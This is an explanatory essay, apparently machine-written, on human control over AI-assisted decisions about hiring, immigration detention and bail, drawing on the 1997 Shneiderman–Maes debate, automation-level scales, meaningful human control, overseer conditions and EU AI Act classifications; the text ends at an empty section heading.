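# Human Control and Personal Autonomy in High-Risk AI Decisions: Employment, Immigration and Criminal Justice

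## Human-centered AI and the decisions at stake

Human-centered AI is a design approach that aims to strengthen human abilities and keep people in charge, instead of replacing them. It grew out of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and researchers now apply it to systems that learn from data or generate text. It matters most where software helps decide what happens to someone, such as which applicants an employer interviews, which migrants an immigration agency detains, and which defendants wait for trial at home. A person usually signs the decision, but software may already have supplied a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Designers, courts and legislators have yet to settle how much control that person really has over the result.

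### The 1997 debate over control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated at two conferences in early 1997 whether the user or the software should take the initiative. Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. Maes defended "software agents", programs that learn a user's habits, keep running in the background and act for the user without waiting for an instruction. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997), by Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, sets out both positions for the second debate. In it, Maes predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation".

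*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), a transcript by Shneiderman and Maes, records Maes's argument that people have to delegate once their load passes a certain point. Computers had come to connect people to a vast and changing network, users had less training than before, and the number of tasks kept growing. One of her laboratory's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and hold its price until near the end of two months. Maes accepted that the owner gives up some control over the details, much as a driver accepts not knowing how the mechanic fixes the car.

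Shneiderman objected that people will take responsibility for a result only if they understand the system and can predict what it will do. He also disliked talk of intelligent, autonomous agents because it encouraged the press to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. By the end, his and Maes's positions were closer than advertised. Maes agreed that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it, and Shneiderman accepted software that adapted out of the user's sight, as in a car engine, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable.

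An audience member then asked about medical systems and cockpits. Maes replied that she had concentrated on applications where errors do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her case for delegation therefore did not extend to bail or asylum. Shneiderman had already shown an example closer to those fields, using records from a juvenile justice department. It plotted 4,700 young offenders by age against the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took much longer. An odd row of points turned out to be young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. The software let officials see a pattern in their own work, including a deadline they were missing, without scoring any of the offenders.

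Both speakers mostly had in mind users who act for themselves and live with the results, as when someone picks a film. A judge who reads a risk score is also a user, but the defendant is the one who may go to jail. Shneiderman took up such cases in a later essay, *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The essay mentions hiring, parole and the screening of refugees "with opaque algorithms" and offers the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop."

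For a current definition, the human factors researcher Wei Xu reviewed the field's competing frameworks in January 2026. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, finds a common core: human-centered AI is a design principle and a counterweight to technology-centered development, and it puts people's needs, values and control first from design through to use. Two of Xu's nine guiding principles bear most on decisions about people. Under "human augmentation", AI supports human judgement instead of replacing it. Under "human controllability", people can understand, influence, oversee and override a system. (Xu credits Shneiderman with the further idea that high automation and high human control can go together.)

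Xu acknowledges that researchers broadly agree on the principles of human-centered AI but have trouble turning them into technical requirements. Capel and Brereton reviewed more than 250 studies and found that the label covered work ranging from algorithmic models of human behaviour to design done jointly with users. A vendor's claim to be human-centered therefore establishes very little. Controllability in practice is what counts, meaning the degree to which people can understand, direct, correct and stop a system in time to make a difference.

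### From a person's data to an outcome

A bail hearing shows the parts of a decision system in order. Court staff collect data about the defendant, such as age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. Software turns the data into a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a hearing. Officials have set a threshold, the score above which a defendant counts as high-risk. The score and threshold together produce a recommendation to release the defendant, release them with conditions, or detain them. In the human step, the judge reads the recommendation, hears the lawyers and decides. The outcome is detention or release and, some months later, a record of whether the defendant came back to court, which developers may use to build the next version of the tool.

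Other systems arrange these parts differently. In hiring, software may remove most applicants before a recruiter reviews the rest. A system that generates text may give the official a summary of an interview or a paragraph on a candidate's strengths instead of a number, and it filters information by leaving details out of the text.

People make choices at every stage, and the threshold for detention is the easiest to overlook. An agency can change it without changing the software. However good the statistics are, setting the threshold is a policy decision about how many people to detain to prevent one missed hearing.

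These decisions involve four parties. The decision-maker is the official, judge or manager formally responsible for the decision. The affected person is the applicant, worker, migrant or defendant the decision is about. The deployer is the employer, agency or court that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that built it. In a small firm, one manager may be both deployer and decision-maker. In a large court system, these roles are rarely combined, and the judge uses software chosen by an administrator who never meets the defendant.

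A minor accident at the second 1997 debate shows how responsibility for an automated system's error can be divided. Maes had pointed to Shneiderman's autofocus camera as an everyday agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was using that camera to photograph the event, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. In a note printed beside the transcript, Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, for giving no instructions; Wexelblat, as the direct user; and perhaps the manufacturer, for a design that gave too little feedback. Deployer, decision-maker and vendor can divide the blame for a wrongful detention in the same way, but the person detained had no part in operating the system.

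### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, such as a defendant marked high-risk who would have come to court. A false negative is a person the system rates low-risk who then misses a hearing or commits an offence.

Some invented figures show how the two trade off. Suppose that 1,000 defendants come before a court and that 100 of them would miss a hearing if released. A tool flags 200 people, and 60 of those are among the 100. That leaves 140 false positives and 40 false negatives. The tool is right about 820 people in 1,000, so its vendor can truthfully advertise 82 percent accuracy, yet seven in ten of the people it flags would have come to court. Now the court lowers the threshold, and the tool flags 350 people, including 80 of the 100. False negatives fall to 20 and false positives rise to 270. (A tool that flagged nobody would be 90 percent accurate, which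 says something about accuracy as a measure.)

False negatives are also easier to notice than false positives. When a released defendant fails to appear, there is a record of it and sometimes press coverage, but a detained defendant has no chance to show that he or she would have come. In hiring, the equivalent of a false positive is a capable applicant whom the ranking drops, and the employer never sees that person work. Decision-makers therefore hear far more about false negatives, which gives a cautious official a reason to prefer a low threshold.

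### What the affected person stands to lose

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a typical hiring tool. It compares CVs and other data with a job description or past hiring records, then gives the recruiter a list of the "top 5 candidates" or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". The applicant in sixth place loses an interview and may never learn why. A single rejection is minor, but the Commission points out that recruitment is the main way into the labour market, and an applicant ranked low at one employer may face the same software at the next.

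An immigration officer deciding whether to detain a migrant while the authorities examine the case may have a software assessment of the risk that the person will disappear or harm someone. The migrant can lose liberty, wages, and easy contact with family and a lawyer without any criminal conviction. A mistake about an asylum claim can send a person back to persecution, and correcting the mistake later does not reliably undo the harm.

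A judge at a bail hearing decides whether to detain or release a defendant whom the law presumes innocent. A defendant jailed for a few weeks can lose a job or a home before any trial. Release carries risks for other people, such as the victim of a new offence or a witness whom the defendant threatens. Any serious argument about these tools has to weigh the risks of both detention and release.

### Why EU law treats these uses as high-risk

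The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, sorts AI systems by the risk of their intended use. High-risk systems remain legal, but their vendors and deployers take on duties, including human oversight. These duties will apply to the uses discussed here from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). An annex lists the high-risk uses in eight areas. The table draws on the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

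| Decision | Point in Annex III | Use that the point covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting an applicant | 4(a) | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates |
| Promoting, monitoring or dismissing a worker | 4(b) | Decisions on the terms or end of a work relationship, allocating tasks by behaviour or traits, evaluating performance |
| Detaining a migrant as a risk | 7(b) | Assessing a security, health or irregular-migration risk that a person poses on or after entry |
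| Granting asylum, a visa or residence | 7(c) | Helping authorities examine applications, including the reliability of evidence |
| Releasing or sentencing a defendant | 6(d) or 8(a) | Assessing the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement; helping a judicial authority interpret facts and apply the law |

The last row has two entries because the annex never mentions bail. Point 6(d) covers law enforcement authorities and those who act for them, while point 8(a) covers judicial authorities, so it is somewhat unclear how they apply to a risk score that one body produces and a judge reads. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists individual crime prediction among nine banned practices. This ban has been in force since February 2025 and covers predictions based solely on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, or on personality traits.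 A reoffending score with a broader basis can be lawful, in which case it counts as high-risk.

The reasons for the list are mostly about power and consequences. In recruitment, the European Commission cites the danger that software will repeat old patterns of discrimination, and the imbalance between candidates and recruiters, who know far more than they do about the job and the market. In migration, it cites the vulnerability of the people concerned and how much is at stake for them, from access to a territory to detention and return.

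The Commission's draft states that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, because it does not change the system's purpose. The recruiters in its ranking example may review and override every recommendation, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Vendors can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Software that scans visa files and sorts them into fixed folders could qualify, but software that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" could not, because applying those labels is already part of assessing the case. The exemption never covers profiling, so it is unavailable for almost any tool that scores a named individual.

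None of this binds judges or immigration officers in American cases, and much of the evidence about risk scores comes from the United States. The annex is still useful because it classifies systems mainly by what they do to people rather than by their technical sophistication.

### The software in use in 2026

Some of the most consequential tools are very simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts consult before trial, adds up weighted points for nine factors such as age, pending charges and earlier failures to appear, a calculation a clerk could do on paper. Tools like this are borderline cases under the AI Act, whose preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

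Ranking systems that learn from data are more complex. Such a hiring tool finds patterns in past applications and hiring decisions, and its developers may be unable to explain briefly why it ranked one candidate above another. Large language models, which generate text, are the newest type of system. Employers use them to read CVs and draft job descriptions, and the British Home Office has tried using them to summarise asylum interviews. Xu contrasts older automated systems, whose fixed rules make their output predictable, with AI systems whose output is probabilistic and whose behaviour can change as they learn.

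These differences affect what a decision-maker can check. A judge who doubts a point score can ask for the nine factors and redo the sum. A recruiter who doubts a learned ranking can at least open the CVs near the bottom and see whether they belong there. An official who doubts a generated summary has to go back to the full interview, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

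## What makes a system controllable

Checking a system's output is only one part of controlling it. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to identify the others, first for remote-controlled machines, then for weapons, and more recently for software used to help make decisions about people.

### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, which later researchers condensed. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It lists every option at level 2, narrows the list at level 3 and suggests a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels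 7 to 10 it acts without asking, and these levels differ mainly in how much the person learns afterwards.

Software that lists the "top 5 candidates" for a job is at level 3, and software that recommends detaining a defendant is at level 4. Software that emails rejections at midnight unless a recruiter objects is at level 6. If the recruiter is too busy to look, the application waits at level 4, but at level 6 the software rejects the applicant.

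In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automated tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In a bail case, software might collect the defendant's record and calculate the risk score on its own, then suggest detention and leave the order for the judge to sign. The judge has full control over whether to sign but relies on the software for the facts and the analysis, and may have no way of noticing if it has attached another person's conviction to the file.

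Levels and stages describe how people and machines divide the work, but not the person's circumstances. A judge with half an hour for a case and a recruiter with ten seconds can both be working at level 4. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Automation and control as separate quantities

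*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) criticizes the ten levels on more basic grounds, because a one-dimensional scale forces a designer who adds automation to give up human control. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

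An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, because nobody could react in time. Playing the piano involves little automation and a lot of human control, and a mousetrap is low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high automation and high control, while avoiding an excess of either. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. The designers believed that one of the automatic flight-control systems could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why aircraft have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

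He describes four versions of a device for pain relief after surgery. A simple morphine drip, low on both axes, delivers a fixed dose. A more automated device uses sensors to vary the dose but does not respond to the pain the patient feels. A third gives the patient a trigger, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The fourth is high on both axes: the patient still squeezes a trigger, but software calculates a safe dose and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre.

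CV screening fits the same grid. Suppose an employer receives 3,000 applications and two versions of a product use the same ranking model. Version A combines high automation with low control, because it rejects the bottom 2,900 and passes 100 to a recruiter who cannot see the rest or change the criteria. Version B also ranks all 3,000 and is about as automated, but it gives the recruiter high control, at least in principle. No rejection goes out until the recruiter releases it, and the recruiter can open any CV, see what lowered its rank, change the criteria and rerun the ranking.

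A recruiter who uses version B to review all 3,000 applications in one eight-hour day has 9.6 seconds for each, without a break. Spending three minutes on each would take 150 hours, or almost 19 working days. A recruiter who uses version A has nearly five minutes for each of the 100 applications that get through, but no control over the other 2,900.

Shneiderman's claim is more plausible if control means control over the ranking as a whole. In one day the recruiter could spend three minutes on each of 160 applications, made up of the top 100 and 60 drawn at random from the rest. Suppose one in twenty of the 2,900 lower-ranked applicants, or 145 people, deserved an interview. The random sample would contain about three of them on average, with about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. Finding one would give the recruiter reason to change the criteria, but the other 142 or so would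 still miss out unless the new ranking happened to move them up. At this volume, one recruiter can have a good deal of control over the policy but very little over most individual decisions.

Shneiderman partly anticipates the problem. He notes that in medical or legal work an alert decision-maker may have time to think about a recommendation, consult a colleague or investigate it further, and he admits that objective measures of control still have to be developed. Without such measures, formal authority can be mistaken for control. Xu, for example, accepts AI systems as possible collaborators provided that people keep "ultimate authority", but even the recruiter with 9.6 seconds per CV has that authority.

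The grid also leaves open whose control counts. Patients who squeeze the trigger control their own pain relief, but recruiters who control a hiring system use it to make decisions about other people. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a set of replies to Shneiderman's later essay, three academics asked designers to involve both a system's users and the other people it affects.

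### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) later set out two conditions for such control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person "in the loop" may control nothing important, as when an operator pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

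Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and extend it to decisions that people make with machines. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under the influence of a powerful drug fails this test because good reasons no longer affect what they do.

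Their first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Suppose software recommends whether an immigration agency should detain a woman while it examines her case. Evidence that she will disappear, a serious illness and a record of attending every appointment are all relevant reasons. One can test for tracking by changing a fact and seeing whether the decision changes. If the agency would detain her whether or not she was ill, the system does not track her illness.

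A system can also give good results for a while by responding to the wrong fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. A detention tool would make a similar mistake if it counted a missed appointment against the woman when the agency had sent the notice to her old address. The condition applies to software, staff and rules together, so an officer who knows about the address and can act on it may make up for the tool's error.

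Tracking does not guarantee a decent outcome. On this account, a military commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon and gets the result he wants has meaningful control of it. Similarly, an agency that set its software to recommend detention for everyone might meet the tracking condition if the relevant reasons were those of its leaders, but would not if they were those of a legislature that had required individual assessment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about whose reasons count, and I expect most of the argument in immigration cases to be about that.

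The second condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. The detention system could fail this condition because no one person understands both. The vendor's statisticians might know that the score is unreliable for people with short records, but regard detention as the officer's business. The officer might expect to answer for the decision, but believe that the score is much more accurate than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders and recommend better training and new liability rules.

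A person can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if they were too drunk by then to decide anything. Likewise, a manager who bought the detention software without asking about its limits may share responsibility for a detention months later.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a hiring case that Kevin Baum and colleagues devised. Herbert, an HR executive, rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of an accredited system. He has good grounds to trust the system, but it is biased against Black women. Herbert does not know he is discriminating, cannot explain the recommendation and is not acting out of prejudice, so it is hard to hold him directly responsible in any of the usual senses. April therefore needs someone higher in the chain of responsibility who can answer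 for the system.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the person overseeing the system. They take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if he or she meets all four conditions below. The examples apply these conditions to the recruiter.

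| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a recruiter could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The override button works, but the rejection emails have already gone out |
| Epistemic access (access to knowledge) | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the remedy | 9.6 seconds is too short to compare a CV with the job |
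| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and follow it through, which includes paying attention | Concentration fails after hours of similar CVs |
| Fitting intentions | A real aim to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | A bonus for filling posts quickly discourages a second look |

Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give the overseer influence. They count an option as real even if it is unattractive. A hard case falls between these two, where an officer may override a recommendation but must write a report each time. The officer has causal power, but Sterz and colleagues point out that having to write the report may deter officers who doubt they can justify an override.

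On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. Effective oversight also requires fitting intentions, because a racist reviewer could meet the other three conditions and use their power to reject applicants of colour. Ordinary job duties can also interfere with oversight. For example, an HR manager told to invite only the best candidates may be unwilling to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people with lower scores. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job, and suggests that stimulating work and freedom to act can support attention and motivation, though they cannot rule out bad intentions.

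### Oversight by an organisation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) spreads oversight across an organisation. Its framework defines oversight as deliberate human action to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Baum and Markus Langer worked on both this framework and the 2024 paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent support.

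Gaube and colleagues keep much of the earlier account. Monitoring depends on knowledge, which they break down into whether the right information is available, whether overseers notice it and whether they interpret it correctly. Intervention depends on causal power, including authority, skill and a workable option. The larger change is that Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, whereas Sterz and colleagues ask whether the overseer meets certain conditions, which an employer can check before using a system. Reduced harm is closer to what matters, but it is difficult to measure in bail or immigration, where false positives are hard to detect.

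The framework has at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and can redesign or stop the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues illustrate these layers with software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound can lower applicants' scores by making the transcripts less accurate, especially for those whose first language is not English. A hiring manager gets a warning about a bad transcript and can assess that applicant independently. A technician compares scores across groups, and a compliance officer examines possible discrimination.

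The example is a planning exercise, and no trial has shown that the arrangement works. It helps the recruiter with 3,000 CVs somewhat, because a technician can find a pattern that nobody would see in 9.6 seconds per CV. But it does not ensure that anyone reads each application carefully, and Gaube and colleagues list large numbers of applicants and limited time as reasons why errors may go undetected. Filling in their template for this case also revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

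### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

Critics object that nobody can apply a standard that depends on the word "meaningful". Liu and Xu, who favour the idea, concede that it has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of publications on health care, found no consistent agreement on which conditions were essential. Kozlovski points out that tracing also contains an undefined term, because "understanding" a system could mean knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. Depending on the meaning chosen, a detention officer might need an afternoon's training or a degree in statistics.

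Sterz and colleagues reply that some vagueness is deliberate, because different uses need different controls. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* similarly treats tracking as a matter of degree. These replies explain why no single checklist suits every system, but a court reviewing a detention still needs to know how much effectiveness is enough, which Sterz and colleagues leave open. The standard is more useful for ruling out clear failures, such as 9.6 seconds per CV, which would probably fall below any sensible threshold.

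Kozlovski raises another difficulty, which a more precise definition would not remove. Sometimes the relevant reasons do not settle which option is best, even after someone has weighed them all. One applicant may have more experience and another more promise, without either being better overall or the two being exactly equal. Kozlovski mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people can settle such choices by committing to one option. But a ranking still puts one applicant above the other, so a recruiter who sees only the ranking may never learn that there was a choice to make. Kozlovski leaves a solution to future research.

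### The moral crumple zone

A nominal overseer may take the blame for a system they had no power to control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

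An immigration officer who has only a few minutes for each file could easily end up in this position. The officer's name is on the detention order, but other people chose the software, the threshold and the caseload.

On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person who lacks causal power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible, so naming such a person as overseer does not transfer responsibility to them. Several people can share responsibility, including those who deployed the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that legal blame without the relevant kind of control is unfair and may be hard to enforce in court. These are good reasons not to blame the officer, but an agency can still do so. Sterz and colleagues also caution that their definition of responsibility is not a blueprint for the law.

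Lack of power can affect how overseers see their own part in a failure. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Their view seems fair, but it is a problem for anyone relying on them to prevent the next crash, because people who think their actions make little difference have less reason to look closely.

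Protecting overseers from unfair blame means looking at who set their working conditions. A manager who gives one recruiter a single day to review 3,000 applications has largely decided how carefully the recruiter will read them. A manager who knew the likely result and could have assigned more people or allowed more time meets the test of responsibility better than the recruiter does.

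## Whose autonomy is at stake, and the case for and against replacing people

Each of these decisions involves the autonomy of at least two people, the person making it and the person it affects, and a safeguard for one may not help the other. For example, giving a recruiter more time to read applications gives the recruiter more control, but it doesn't tell applicants why they were rejected or what they could do about it.

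### Discretion and self-government

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, define autonomy as self-government and distinguish local from global autonomy. A patient who can refuse an operation has local autonomy over that choice. Global autonomy covers the larger course of a person's life, such as their work and home. Defendants have almost no local autonomy over a bail hearing, since nobody asks whether they agree to it. They can still protect some of their global autonomy if they understand the decision well enough to correct a mistake, meet the conditions of release or find someone to look after their children.

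The judge's autonomy at the same hearing is discretion, the freedom to weigh evidence and reach a conclusion that the rules do not fully dictate. Judges hold this freedom for the benefit of other people, and a judge who released defendants according to mood would be abusing it. Unlike a defendant's interest in running his or her own life, discretion needs a justification, usually that it leads to better decisions.

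The case of Eric Loomis shows how a court can protect the judge's discretion while neglecting the defendant. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing*, recount how Wisconsin prosecutors charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the scores even though the report included a warning that they were unsuitable for deciding how severe a sentence should be. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The ruling left that decision to the judge, but Loomis still could not check how the software had turned his history into a score, because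 the court did not give him the formula.

### What a person could reasonably accept

Loomis might have received the same sentence without the scores, so it is hard to say how they harmed him. Rubel and colleagues argue that the court still wronged him. Their test is whether each person subject to a system could reasonably endorse the principles that allow its use. The answer depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it puts an unjustified extra burden on some people.

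Teresa Wagner, a physical education teacher in Tennessee, had good grounds to reject the system that rated her. The state required schools to evaluate teachers partly on pupils' test results, but her subject had no test, so her rating included the whole school's average. In 2013–14 that average fell from the best possible score to the worst. Observers still rated her own lessons excellent, yet her overall rating dropped to middling and she lost a bonus. She might have accepted the same score as private feedback, because less would have depended on it.

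Houston's school district went further and dismissed teachers based solely on a vendor's scores. It refused to correct clerical errors because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. A veto for head teachers would have restored some managerial discretion, but teachers still could not have checked the scores.

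The test lists considerations without weighting them, so a defendant and a victim could both be reasonable and still disagree about how many false positives are acceptable. It also does not favour people over software, since an asylum seeker whose chances depend on which judge hears the case has as much reason to object as Wagner did.

### Explanation and self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) gives a more practical account of what affected people need. They need "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others. Such institutions need not use computers, and the paper opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which neither the police nor the inspector can tell Josef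 K. what he has done.

Vredenburgh argues that a right must protect an important interest, be necessary to protect it, and impose a tolerable burden. Kyle Behm's case supports the claim of necessity. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and could do little with a score of "red". To dispute the test, they would need to know why the employer considered it relevant to the job.

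Cost is the harder problem, because a short explanation may leave out what matters and a personal one may be too expensive to produce. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions outline their rules and that experts help people use these explanations free of charge. For example, an Australian welfare system averaged each claimant's yearly income across the year, which led to accusations that people with seasonal work had been overpaid. Anyone who knew that rule could have spotted the flaw. An outline would be less useful to someone whose file contained a stranger's conviction, since the rule might be sound and only the data wrong.

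Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that people have no right to most kinds of explanation for most decisions. Their position is plausible where a correction would solve the problem, because someone whose file contains a stranger's conviction mainly needs it deleted. But people can't ask for a correction if they don't know what their file contains, so they need at least that information.

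### The case for replacing human decision-makers

American asylum cases provide some of the clearest evidence against leaving decisions to people. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions at every level of the asylum system, including about 140,000 by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. If the two judges heard a similar mix of cases, at least one must have been more than 41 percentage points away from the right rate, whatever that was.

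A fixed formula would remove that lottery by treating identical files identically. Its decisions could still be wrong, since a system that refused everybody would also be consistent. Software trained on the Miami decisions might settle on a rate between the two judges' rates that neither would defend. Developers would struggle to measure its errors, because governments rarely learn what happened to the people they sent back. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better hiring and training of judges.

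In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest argument against requiring a human decision-maker. He considers whether a right to one would make decisions more accurate, respect the people concerned, ensure reasoned and individual treatment, or benefit society more widely. He concludes that none of these grounds justifies a general right.

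On accuracy, Huq cites federal sentencing. Until 2005, judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory, and one study found that differences between judges doubled. A defendant who got a harsh judge could receive six months more. Huq admits that a difference between judges does not by itself prove that a system is flawed, since that depends on the purpose of punishment. Simulations of bail decisions also suggest that software could make fewer errors than judges.

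He also doubts that a human hearing is more respectful. A hurried official may humiliate people or take a dislike to them, and some claimants might prefer an impersonal system. He mentions that residents pressured Flint, Michigan, into giving up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. When people made the choices instead, they found far fewer defective pipes.

Huq argues against a general right to human review, using a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed an automated background check and lost federal housing assistance. A conscientious official looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. Huq accepts that the official corrected a real error, but objects that a general right of review would also attract people whom the software had correctly refused. Reviewers would believe some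 of them, and people with money or education would be more likely to appeal.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and all of them appeal. A reviewer who reverses 80 percent of the wrong refusals corrects 40 mistakes. If the same reviewer also reverses 10 percent of the 950 correct refusals, that adds 95 wrongful approvals, and total errors rise from 50 to 105. But the review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is at least 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful approval. That seems likely in asylum cases, where a wrongful refusal can return someone to persecution. The net error rate, which is central to Huq's argument, is therefore a poor guide in those cases.

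Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, a tool would have to use sound data and meet the normal standards of its industry, and auditors would look for faults across the whole system. He excludes matters with too little historical data or no measurable outcome. He also excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he did not expect machines to handle in the foreseeable future. Language models have since weakened that prediction, because they can now read an entire case file and argue either side of a moral question. But it is still hard to test whether their conclusions are right when there are no agreed answers to compare them with.

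### Whether people and software do better together

One compromise is to keep a person and give them AI software, but the evidence for it is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23 of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

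Combining people with AI tended to improve the result when the people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at recognising the software's mistakes.

The technology in these experiments is now outdated, but a trial conducted after the review's cut-off found a similar pattern with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it. GPT-4 is also long out of date. As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and on this evidence untrained reviewers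 will lower accuracy more often.

That conclusion applies to tasks with a known right answer, such as a diagnosis. A bail decision also involves a judgement about how much risk justifies taking away someone's liberty, and accuracy scores do not measure the quality of that judgement.

### Individual consideration, accountability and legitimacy

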